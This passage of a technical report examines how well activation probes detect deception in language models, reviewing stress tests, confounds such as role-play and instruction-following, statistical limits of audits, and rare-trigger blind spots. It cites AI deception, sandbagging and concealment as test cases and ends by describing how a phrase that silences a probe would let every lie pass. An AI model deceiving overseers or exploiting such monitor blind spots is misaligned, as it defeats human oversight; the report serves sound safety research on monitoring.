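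More data might not remove the rest, because the average difference between two groups of texts may differ from the change that an edit produces. Biographies of male and female surgeons may differ in career length or specialty as well as in pronouns. Erasing the average difference removes a mixture of these features, so swapping the pronouns can still move the activation in a direction that the probe reads.

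## Stress tests of deception and lie probes

Klein's probes read properties such as sentiment and occupation, which people can usually agree on. Deception is harder to define, and in the texts used to train deception probes, it often appears together with other properties, such as an instruction to lie. Several studies from 2026 tested these probes on texts that separate deception from those properties. The probes made many errors, but only some of the errors show that a probe's score depends on something other than its target.

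### Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes

Most of these tests include probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Their instruction-pair probe, described earlier, is trained to distinguish factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest from those that follow an instruction to be dishonest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) includes two others in its comparison. The role-play probe is trained on short scenarios in which a character has an incentive to tell the truth or to deceive. The self-description probe, which uses almost no training data, is the difference between the model's activations for "Yes" and "No" as answers to the question "Are you being deceptive?"

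According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the instruction-pair probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. The probe did this well after training only on simple facts, but it also gave high scores to some completely honest responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that it might detect the topic of deception instead of deception itself.

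### Three explanations for a failure

When a probe fails on new texts, there are at least three possible explanations:

1. The score reads a nuisance. For example, role-play may raise it even when nobody is deceiving anyone.
2. The label covers several concepts. "Deceptive" can mean that a statement is false, that the speaker intends to mislead, or that the model is following an instruction to lie. The probe may track one of these while the test labels another.
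3. The training data lacked this kind of deception. A probe that learned from invented facts may not respond to omissions.

A probe fails exclusivity only if it depends on a nuisance variable. One that responds only to invented facts is exclusive for that narrower target, even if it misses every deceptive omission.

The direction of the errors helps to distinguish these explanations. If a probe doesn't respond to some kind of lie, those lies get the same scores as honest texts and the AUROC is about 0.5. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the probe responds to a difference between the lies and honest texts, but scores the lies lower. False alarms are also informative, because a failure to respond to some lies wouldn't explain why a probe flags honest texts.

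Leakage measures alone don't make this distinction, because a difference between kinds of lie can count as leakage, as severity did earlier. An evaluator therefore has to look at the honest texts separately.

### Which falsehoods count as deception

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often study concepts such as deception without a definition precise enough to measure. Their main example is intention, which is hard to define formally. The same deceptive-looking output could come from an ambiguous instruction, role-play, a learned habit of finishing the task, or a genuine internal goal.

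How a test defines lying can reverse its result. Gupta and colleagues asked a model to complete statements as a 14th-century farmer would. They labelled the resulting falsehoods honest because they come from the character's limited knowledge, not from a wish to mislead. Von Klinski and colleagues used a similar character, a dogmatic medieval physician, but labelled his falsehoods lies. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as its default assistant persona when it has no incentive to lie. They reason that users receive the same false information whether or not the model is playing a character.

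Both studies tested Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-play probe on Llama 3.3 70B. It flagged 96% of the farmer's statements, which counts as a failure, but its AUROC of 0.94 on von Klinski and colleagues' 15 characters counts as a success. The results are compatible because the probe gave high scores to falsehoods told in character in both cases, and whether that is a fault depends on what the probe is for.

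Vague definitions also produce faulty labels. Gupta and colleagues audited DeceptionBench, a collection of 150 scenarios for measuring deception, and found that 27 had at least one prompt that omitted a fact the label depended on. One prompt instructs the model to present a certificate for a charitable donation but doesn't mention that the donation never took place. Because the prompt gives no sign that presenting the certificate would deceive anyone, a good deception probe would give a compliant response a low score. The benchmark would count that score as an error.

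### Honest sarcasm, games and recitals

Gupta and colleagues built their stress tests from texts that resemble deception but contain no intent to deceive. In some, the model is sarcastic, plays a game of "wrong answers only" or speaks as a character with limited knowledge. In others, it recites, paraphrases or translates a lie that somebody else has written. These are the false-positive rates for two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes:

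| Honest text | Instruction-pair probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| "Wrong answers only" | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Counterfactual | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Recital | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Alien | below 36% | below 36% |
| Paraphrase | below 36% | below 36% |
| Translation | below 36% | below 36% |

Gaps in the training data can't explain false alarms on this scale. If the target is intent to deceive, the probes are reading a nuisance variable, which Gupta and colleagues suggest could be role-play, factual error or the general topic of deception.

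The tests don't determine which of these it is, because most of them change several properties at once. The recital test is the most informative because it keeps the words of the lie and changes only their purpose. In this test, an actor rehearsing a scene repeats a line from the original deceptive examples, such as an excuse about a grandmother's surgery.

The low rates are harder to interpret, because they don't necessarily mean that the probes detected the absence of intent. In the published alien example, the character says that Russia is the largest country on Earth, which is true. In the paraphrase and translation examples, the model adds honest remarks about its own work, which lower the average if their tokens score low.

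The tests also contain no lies, so they can't show whether the probes still score lies higher than honest sarcasm. A false-positive rate depends on the threshold, and a higher threshold might work better for creative writing. An operator who used one threshold for all texts would still get the false alarms.

### Falsehoods told in character

Von Klinski and colleagues examined how a probe's score depends on whether an answer is true when the model plays a character who rejects basic facts. They wrote system prompts for 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a wizard and a Ptolemaic astronomer, and collected 1,486 yes-or-no questions where a character's beliefs conflict with reality. Three language models answered each question twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant. After automated filtering and a manual check by the first author, they had 8,916 responses.

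In these original pairs, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could get a perfect AUROC by detecting which prompt was used. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also inserted both answers after the same character prompt and, as a control, both after the assistant prompt.

Three smaller tests each set truth against one suspected nuisance:

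- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, so that the next wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree.
- **Compliance.** The system prompt demands a format, such as square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it.

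The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for eight earlier probes, a chat-adapted version of one of them, and von Klinski and colleagues' own probe.

| Training data | Original pairs | Same character prompt | Same assistant prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
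| Instruction pairs, principal components | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Instruction pairs, regression | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same context | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
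| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Statements plus forced-opposite questions (new) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The follow-up probe shows the problem most clearly. It ranked false answers above true ones almost perfectly after the assistant prompt, but usually reversed that ranking for the same answers after a character prompt. Its score seems to depend on whether an answer fits the role that the prompt assigns. This is more complicated than the leakage in C + 0.4N, where the nuisance adds the same amount to every score under a given prompt, so the ranking stays correct.

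### Which training data separate truth from its correlates

Probes trained with system prompts that carried no information about the label did best under the shared character prompt. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same context fell only from 0.91 to 0.90, while the instruction-pair regression fell from 0.86 to 0.44. But keeping label information out of the system prompt is not always enough. The probe for statements in chat format was also stable on Llama, but it fell from 0.67 to 0.22 on Gemma 4 31B.

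On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test. The exception, the self-description probe, ranked the original pairs in reverse. A likely reason is that truth and obedience usually coincide in training. For example, when a user asks the model to state a fact, a true statement is also the obedient response.

Von Klinski and colleagues broke this link by adding forced-opposite questions. For example, a system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The correct answer, "Yes", disobeys the prompt and is very unlikely, but is still labelled "honest". Adding these questions to the chat-format statements raised AUROC from 0.11 to 1.00 on the compliance test and from 0.89 to 0.98 under the shared character prompt. The result was almost the same when the questions covered only topics already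 in the training data, which is good evidence that the combination of truth with disobedience made the difference.

The original truth probe reads the last token of a statement. Reading the marker that ends the model's turn instead raised its AUROC on the original pairs from 0.63 to 0.90. A probe can therefore score poorly because it reads the wrong token, and not only because of nuisances or missing kinds of lie.

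Von Klinski and colleagues say that their probe's perfect scores on the three nuisance tests are unsurprising because they designed its training data to separate these properties. The scores also don't prove that the probe reads only its target concept. Let C be 1 for a false answer and N be 1 for a disobedient one. In the compliance test N = 1 − C, so a score that also rises with disobedience, such as C + 0.4N, equals 0.4 + 0.6C and still has an AUROC of 1. A score that treated disobedience as a sign of honesty would also pass. The control with the shared assistant prompt makes that unlikely, because obedience and truth coincide there and the new probe still had an AUROC of 0.98.

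A probe that passes the nuisance tests may still be affected by other nuisances. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe scored at least 0.99 on all three nuisance tests but 0.17 under the shared character prompt. The new probe did worst on fictional characters, with an AUROC of 0.69 for the wizard on Gemma 3 27B. Results also varied greatly between models. On the compliance test, the probe for true and false replies to the same context scored 0.03 on Llama, 0.99 on Gemma 3 and 0.36 on Gemma 4, so a pass on one model is weak evidence of a pass on another.

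### Detecting the instruction to lie

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* provides direct evidence that a probe can detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. Gemma 3 models were told to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. They often failed to lie when told to, and 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may have been correct.

The paper tested the probes separately on false answers and on correct answers that followed a dishonest instruction, and whether the model actually lied made almost no difference to the AUROC. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.998 on the false answers and 0.999 on the correct ones. For the 27-billion-parameter model, it was 1.000 and 0.998.

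If the target is a false statement, a probe should ignore the instruction, but these probes depend on it almost completely. If the target is an intention to deceive, the high scores could be correct, because the model may have intended to lie and failed. As with the instruction pairs, the data can't separate the intention from the instruction.

The instruction pairs have another drawback for detecting false statements. Both halves of a pair contain the same statement, so whether it is true doesn't vary within the pair, and the pairs train the probe to read the nuisance variable instead.

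### Entropy and writing style

Another suspected nuisance is the model's uncertainty about its next token, because earlier work found that models' predictions had higher entropy when the models were lying. *Pressure-Testing* estimated this entropy at the probe's layer and regressed it out. The AUROC fell by at most 0.004 across four models and three data sets. The strongest correlation between entropy and a probe's score was 0.454, and the sign varied.

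Entropy is therefore not the main reason for the probes' accuracy, but it could still affect their scores. For example, the score C + 0.4N depends on N but keeps its perfect AUROC when N is regressed out. The correlations also don't show whether entropy affects the scores, because they don't hold deception fixed.

In the same paper, the models answered in eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean and robotic. Probes trained without styled examples had an average AUROC of 0.652 on the smallest model, 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.609 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.485 on the largest.

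Each comparison was between honest and deceptive answers in the same style, so a style that raised all scores equally would not have lowered the AUROC. The features that separated the two classes in plain text must have become less useful. The paper suggests that the two instructions had produced slight style differences, which the style prompts overrode. Those differences would be a nuisance variable, but the model may also represent deception differently in different styles.

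The paper attributes the collapse in the largest model to narrow training data, because a probe trained on four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four. But this probe also used a different layer, where a probe trained without styled examples already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles. The styled examples therefore added 0.062, and the change of layer seems to account for most of the recovery.

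### One probe or several

Deception may be too varied for a single probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested this on Gemma 2 9B with instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, forgery and white lies. A probe trained with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' default instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten test sets. The best single alternative, chosen on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each test set raised the average to 0.797.

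The larger gain overestimates what a user could achieve, because each winning probe was chosen after its test results were known. Two further checks suggest that part of the gain is real. When each test set was split in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. On synthetic texts with a known kind of deception, the matching probe beat the default probe for 12 of the 16 kinds, but it was among the three best probes for only eight.

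These results are consistent with a label that covers several concepts, some of which were missing from the default probe's training. That explanation doesn't account for every error. On questions from the MASK benchmark, where models know the facts but face pressure to lie, the default probe's AUROC was 0.374. In one example, the model acts as a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to omit or play down information. The default probe flags the model's truthful admission that the company knew about a software problem. The paper suggests that the probe treats the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the compliance problem that von Klinski and colleagues found.

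The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. The paper concludes that the probes detect intent rather than content. However, instructions would matter just as much if the probes detected some other effect of the prompt, as the results for failed lies in *Pressure-Testing* suggest.

### Transfer to new kinds of lie

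Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on Mistral Small 3.1 24B with examples from DolusChat, a collection of truthful and dishonest replies. On a test where the model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous, five kinds of probe at two depths had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe trained on half of this test set reached 0.94 to 0.95 on the other half, but it read activations from a follow-up question instead of the response.

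If the first probes had merely lacked this kind of lie in training, their AUROCs should have been about 0.5. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to invented facts. A simpler explanation may be that the probes detect signs of refusal. A false claim not to know how to do something hazardous resembles a safe refusal, while an honest answer may contain harmful details. A probe that scored refusals as honest would therefore rate these lies as more honest than the truthful answers.

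They also trained separate probes on invention, omission and exaggeration. None of these probes was the best on every test, and a probe trained on a mixture of all three was never the best on any test. If probes failed only because their training data lacked some kinds of lie, one would expect the mixture to help more. This evidence is weak because the comparison used one type of probe and no significance tests.

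*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) provides more direct evidence that useful information was already in the training data. Its probe for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on role-play scenarios, had AUROCs of 0.706 and 0.874 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

They then restricted the probe to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. With 8 to 15 components chosen using labelled test-domain examples, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading test and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. That data had therefore contained a transferable signal, which the full probe had mixed with directions that didn't transfer.

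Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe each component and judge whether it would generalise, without access to the test domains. A probe on the highest-rated components reached 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test but only 0.662 on sandbagging. They believe the original probe relied on surface features of the role-play scenarios, which would be a nuisance variable. However, they did not change the components to measure their effects, and some of the directions that failed to transfer may instead encode a form of deception specific to role-play.

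### Which earlier tests could have revealed these failures

The studies don't report selectivity, a bottleneck bound or Klein's counterfactual shift for the failing probes, so the answers below are analysis, not experimental results.

| Failure | Selectivity | Bottleneck bound on the training data | Nuisance edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores for correct answers after an instruction to lie | No | Only with new labels | Yes |
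| Scores that follow compliance | No | No | Yes |
| False alarms on sarcasm and recital | No | No | Yes, with a precise definition |
| Lower AUROC in new styles | No | No | Partly |
| Reversed ranking for denied knowledge | No | No | Only with the right guess |
| No response to an unfamiliar kind of lie | No | No | No |

Selectivity fails as a test in every case because, as explained earlier, control probes perform at chance (50%) on new transcripts. *Pressure-Testing*'s probe for the 27-billion-parameter model was 98% accurate, so its selectivity would be about 48 points whether it read lies or instructions.

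The bottleneck bound depends on the labels. Suppose half of all texts follow an instruction to lie, and a yes-or-no probe detects this instruction perfectly. If the label is the instruction, the surplus is zero. Now suppose the label is whether the answer is false, and 35% of answers after the instruction to lie are correct, as are all answers after the instruction to be honest. The probe then flags 26% of the texts with correct answers, and its surplus is 0.56 bits. Checking the answers and relabelling them would have revealed the problem, but the surplus alone would not have been enough to identify the instruction as the cause.

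Even the stress test would not raise the bound for compliance, because compliance and truth are perfectly confounded in it. A score that tracks only compliance therefore has no surplus there, even if its AUROC is also zero. The bound would rise only on data that included correct answers in the required format and wrong answers that break it. Likewise, sarcasm and recital would raise the bound only if the evaluator had thought to include them.

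A simple nuisance edit would expose a probe's dependence on whether the answer follows instructions. An evaluator could keep the answer "[13]" and change the required format from square brackets to parentheses. The answer would still be correct, so any change in the score would come from the prompt. To test the effect of an instruction to lie, the evaluator could keep the answer and swap the system prompt.

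Von Klinski and colleagues already have the texts for this second kind of edit, because they placed the same answers after both character and assistant prompts. The AUROC for each prompt doesn't show how far the character prompt shifts the probe's scores, since adding a constant to every score after that prompt would leave its AUROC unchanged. The evaluator should also measure the shift separately for true and false answers, because the character prompt may raise the follow-up probe's scores for true answers and lower them for false ones, and the average over both could be close to zero.

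Turning a lie into a recital removes the intent to deceive, so it is not a valid edit if deception is defined by intent, because it changes the target. A better comparison would have an actor recite a false excuse and then a true one. Neither recital deceives anyone, so a difference in score would suggest that the probe responds to whether the line is false.

An evaluator could rewrite an answer in another style and measure how much the probe's score changes, but would also have to check whether lies still score higher than honest answers within each style.

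The denials of hazardous knowledge are a harder case because nobody has established which nuisance property reversed the ranking. Replacing the hazardous topic with a harmless one would test the refusal explanation. If the score did not change, the cause could still be another property that nobody had thought to edit.

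## What a finite test set can establish

When an evaluator edits the right property and finds no clear change in the probe's score, the probe may ignore that property, or the test set may be too small to reveal the effect. Statistical methods can distinguish these cases if the evaluator has specified the nuisance property and the probe has only a few possible outputs. They are much less useful for testing whether a continuous score depends on anything at all in the text.

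### When no difference appears

Suppose a probe flags 5 of 50 honest role-play transcripts and 2 of 50 other honest transcripts. The difference between 10% and 4% is not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but this does not show that role-play has no effect on false alarms. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 14 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a large, harmful increase in false alarms.

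Scientists often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, almost all of which based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test instead starts from the assumption that there is a difference large enough to matter, and asks whether the data rule it out. The standard procedure has four steps:

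1. State a tolerance in advance, such as one percentage point in either direction.
2. Test the hypothesis that role-play raises the false-alarm rate by one point or more.
3. Test the hypothesis that role-play lowers it by one point or more.
4. Declare the rates equivalent only if the data reject both hypotheses.

With each test at the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies wholly within the tolerance, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*. Klein's comparison of AUROCs, described earlier, has the same form. A difference can be both statistically significant and equivalent to zero. For example, an interval from 0.3 to 0.7 points would show that role-play affects the probe, but by an amount within the tolerance. The interval from −2 to 14 points shows neither an effect nor equivalence.

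Tomek and colleagues know of no universal rule for choosing the tolerance and recommend that researchers justify it by its practical consequences. If a monitor screens 100,000 honest role-play transcripts a day, one percentage point means 1,000 extra transcripts for people to review, which may be too many for some operators but not others.

### How many transcripts an equivalence test needs

Lakens gives an approximate formula for the sample size. For false-alarm rates, it becomes

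n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² p(1 − p)/d²,

where n is the number of honest transcripts in each group, p is the false-alarm rate in both groups, and d is the tolerance. For tests at the 5% level and an 80% chance of passing when the rates are truly equal, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 1.282.

The certificate proposed at the start of this report has a tolerance of one percentage point. If the true false-alarm rate is 2%, the evaluator needs about 3,360 honest transcripts with role-play and the same number without it. At a rate of 10%, the number rises to about 15,400 per group. An operator who cares only about increases in false alarms can omit the third step, which lowers the number at a 2% rate to about 2,420 per group.

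With 500 transcripts per group and a true rate of 2%, the smallest tolerance that the test would establish 80% of the time is 2.6 points. Many of the test sets described earlier are therefore too small to establish a one-point tolerance, even for a probe with no leakage.

### Holding the target fixed

The absence of nuisance leakage is a form of conditional independence, with the target held fixed. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved a limit on testing for this when the variable held fixed is continuous. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the true distribution, it also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real dependence.

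*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two quantities that both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The two are independent once that digit is known, but an analyst who doesn't know to look there will conclude that they are strongly dependent and that the third quantity is irrelevant. Each exact value of a continuous variable occurs only once in the data, so the analyst must compare cases with similar values and assume that nothing important changes between them.

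The theorem does not apply to a deception label with two values. Shah and Peters point out that an evaluator can then run an ordinary independence test within each class. For example, the evaluator could shuffle the role-play labels among the honest transcripts many times and check how often the difference in scores is at least as large as in the real data. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that some tests keep their false positive rate within the chosen limit at every sample size and detect any dependence with enough data, provided the variable held fixed is discrete.

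Continuous severity ratings would bring the problem back, but a few severity levels would not. An evaluator who writes the transcripts can also solve it by tossing a coin to decide whether each one contains role-play. The evaluator then knows the distribution of role-play at every severity, and Sutherland lists this kind of knowledge among the assumptions that make valid and useful tests possible. Another assumption on the list is that the distribution changes smoothly with the variable being controlled for.

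Many practical tests offer a weaker guarantee, that for any one distribution the error rate eventually falls to 5% or less as the sample grows. Sutherland proves that even a test with this weaker guarantee cannot detect every dependence when the variable held fixed is continuous. However, such a test can eventually detect all dependence above a chosen size.

### Information about the whole text

Role-play is either present or absent, so a score can carry at most one bit about it, but a continuous score could carry far more information about the text as a whole. One score might be drawn at random within each class, and another might be an arbitrary but fixed code for each text. The random score has no surplus, while the code could identify every text. A test set usually contains each text only once, so an evaluator may be unable to tell from the data which score is which. Knowing that the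 probe is deterministic doesn't help much because, as explained earlier, the surplus of a noise-free continuous score is uninformative.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a general limit on such estimates. Suppose a method uses N examples to calculate a lower bound on mutual information, and the bound is correct with 99% confidence for every possible distribution. Then, if N is at least 50, the bound will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, however large the true mutual information is. For 2,000 examples, this limit is about 20 nats.

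Their argument for the closely related KL divergence depends on rare events. A property with a probability of at most 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of not occurring in N examples. Two distributions that differ only in such a property can therefore easily produce the same sample, so a method guaranteed to be correct for both can't return a value that is wrong for either.

This limit does not matter for a yes-or-no nuisance, which carries at most one bit, far below the limit. Estimates without a guarantee can also be accurate when there is a lot of information to measure. In a simulation with a true value of 18.41 nats, McAllester and Stratos obtained 18.38 by subtracting one cross-entropy from another. But when they applied the same method to randomly paired news articles, which should share almost no information, the estimate was −2.38 bits. An error that large would far exceed the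 leakage a probe's certificate has to exclude.

### A confidence interval for the bottleneck bound

The bottleneck bound on the surplus is easier to estimate because it is an average over texts. Each text contributes a penalty, which is its squared deviation from the reference mean for its class divided by twice the noise variance σ². McAllester and Stratos give an interval for the average of any loss between 0 and a maximum F. With probability 1 − δ, the true average lies within

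F √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

of the average over N examples. Using this interval for the bottleneck bound requires three conditions:

- The texts are independent draws from the distribution that the certificate names.
- The evaluator fixes the probe, the reference means and the noise variance before using the test texts.
- The penalty has a known maximum.

The last condition fails for an ordinary score, because a squared deviation of the kind Almudévar and colleagues use has no upper limit. A text that appears once in a million could have a penalty large enough to dominate the true average, and a sample of 2,000 would almost certainly miss it. As Sutherland recounts, Bahadur and Savage showed in 1956 that no useful test of whether an average is zero can guarantee its error rate for every distribution with finite variance.

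The operator can give the penalty a maximum by clipping the scores. Suppose the reference means are 1 and −1, σ² = 1, and the monitor changes any score above 2 to 2 and any score below −2 to −2. The largest deviation is then 3, for an honest text that scores 2, and the largest penalty is 4.5 nats. With 2,000 transcripts, the 95% interval extends 0.14 nats either side of the measured average, so from a measured bound of 0.125 nats the operator can conclude only that the true value is below about 0.26. With this formula, a margin of 0.01 nats would take about 370,000 transcripts. Methods that also use the observed variance of the penalty can give narrower intervals, but they need the same three conditions.

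### A worked audit

The following constructed example shows what an evaluator can learn about a named nuisance from 2,000 transcripts. There are 500 in each combination of target and nuisance, and the probe flags these shares of them:

| | Role-play | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 97% | 93% |
| Honest | 30% | 2% |

Role-play is equally common in the two classes, so H(N|C) is 1 bit. The nuisance leakage of the probe's decision can be calculated from the flag rates:

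1. Among honest transcripts, the overall flag rate is 16%, and the entropy of the decision is 0.634 bits. Once role-play is known, the entropy is 0.881 bits with role-play and 0.141 bits without it, an average of 0.511. The leakage is 0.634 − 0.511 = 0.123 bits.
2. Among deceptive transcripts, the overall flag rate is 95%, and the same calculation gives 0.286 − 0.280 = 0.006 bits.
3. The two classes are equally large, so the average leakage is about 0.065 bits.

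This is less than 7% of the maximum, even though role-play makes a false alarm fifteen times as likely. The number of bits is low because most of the probe's decisions only slightly change the probability that a transcript contains role-play. When the probe flags an honest transcript, that probability rises from 50% to 94%, but the probe flags only 16% of honest transcripts. For the other 84%, the probability falls only to 42%. Averaging with the deceptive class, where role-play makes little difference, then almost halves the number of bits.

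Sampling error matters little here. The 95% interval for the 30% rate extends about 4 points either way, and the interval for the 2% rate runs from about 1% to 3.7%. The 28-point difference is also accurate to within about 4 points. An evaluator can calculate an upper limit on the leakage by slightly widening the intervals for the four rates, so that all four are correct together with 95% confidence. The largest leakage compatible with those intervals is about 0.10 bits. The evaluator can calculate this limit because the decision has only two values. A continuous score could encode role-play in its thirtieth decimal place, where no practical test would find it, but rounding the score to a few values before anyone sees it removes this possibility.

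The decision's surplus over the whole text equals its entropy within each class, which averages 0.46 bits. Apart from sampling error, this is an upper limit on the leakage from any nuisance. But it is seven times the leakage about role-play, and it doesn't show what the remaining 0.40 bits depend on.

### Why bits need error rates beside them

A certificate that reported only 0.065 bits would not show what an operator most needs to know, which is the kind of errors the probe makes. A second probe that flags 70% of deceptive role-play, 98% of other deceptive text, 3% of honest role-play and 7% of other honest text has exactly the same leakage. But the first probe wastes reviewers' time by flagging honest role-play, while the second misses 30% of deceptive role-play.

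The number of bits also depends on how common the nuisance is. If role-play occurred in 1% of honest transcripts, the first probe's leakage in that class would fall from 0.123 to 0.008 bits, although the probe would still flag 30% of honest role-play. An evaluator should therefore report the error rate in each of the four cells, with its confidence interval and sample size, alongside any figure in bits. An operator can also use these rates to calculate the overall false-alarm rate for a different mixture of texts, provided that the new transcripts resemble the tested ones within each cell. If role-play occurred in 10% of honest transcripts, for example, the overall rate would be 4.8% instead of 16%.

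### Rare triggers

Suppose a probe detects every lie except in transcripts that contain a certain phrase, which it never flags. If 0.1% of transcripts contain the phrase, regardless of whether they are deceptive, the entropy of its presence is

−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 = 0.0114 bits.

The phrase is so rare that even a score that reveals its presence every time would stay under a leakage limit of 0.02 bits, so the probe would pass while missing every lie that contains the phrase. The bottleneck bound would also barely change, because it is an average over all deceptive transcripts. With reference means of 1 and −1 and a noise variance of 1, moving these lies' scores from 1 to −1 adds 2 nats to the penalty for each but only 0.002 nats to the average.

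Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe the same weakness in language models, whose training minimises an average loss and can leave very bad outputs on a few inputs. They note that with large-scale use, such rare failures can become certain to happen eventually. A monitor that screens a million transcripts a day would encounter the phrase about 1,000 times.

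A random test set can easily miss a rare property. If a property occurs in 0.1% of transcripts, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no examples of it, and a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance.

The same calculation gives a limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. If a probe misses no lies in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials in which no patient had a particular side effect, because seeing no cases doesn't show that the drug never causes it. The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*,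 so a cell of 500 transcripts with no failures has a limit of 0.6%.

The trials must be independent. Suppose an evaluator makes 3,000 transcripts by writing 30 variants of each of 100 scenarios. If the probe always treats the variants of a scenario alike, there are only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit is 3%.

Random sampling is impractical for establishing much lower failure rates, since a limit of one in a million requires three million trials without a failure. When the true probability is far below 1/n, n trials will almost always contain no failures, so they can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes this point about language models' outputs. Parulekar and Liu instead break a rare event into a series of more common ones. Their method starts with many activations, discards those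 furthest from the failure, replaces them with altered copies of the rest, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares kept in each round, so a probability of one in a million could come from six rounds that each keep one in ten.

One method estimates the probability that a model outputs a particular token by drawing new activations from a fitted model of typical ones. It has been tested on transformers with one, two and four layers. A probe's score is also a function of activations, so an evaluator could try to use the method to estimate the probability that the probe misses a lie. However, the estimate can be wrong if the fit is poor, so it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that three million independent trials would.

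Even that guarantee would hold only for the distribution the evaluator sampled. If a user discovers the phrase that keeps the probe from firing and puts it in every transcript, the probe will miss every lie, although its failure rate in the audit was 0.1% or less.
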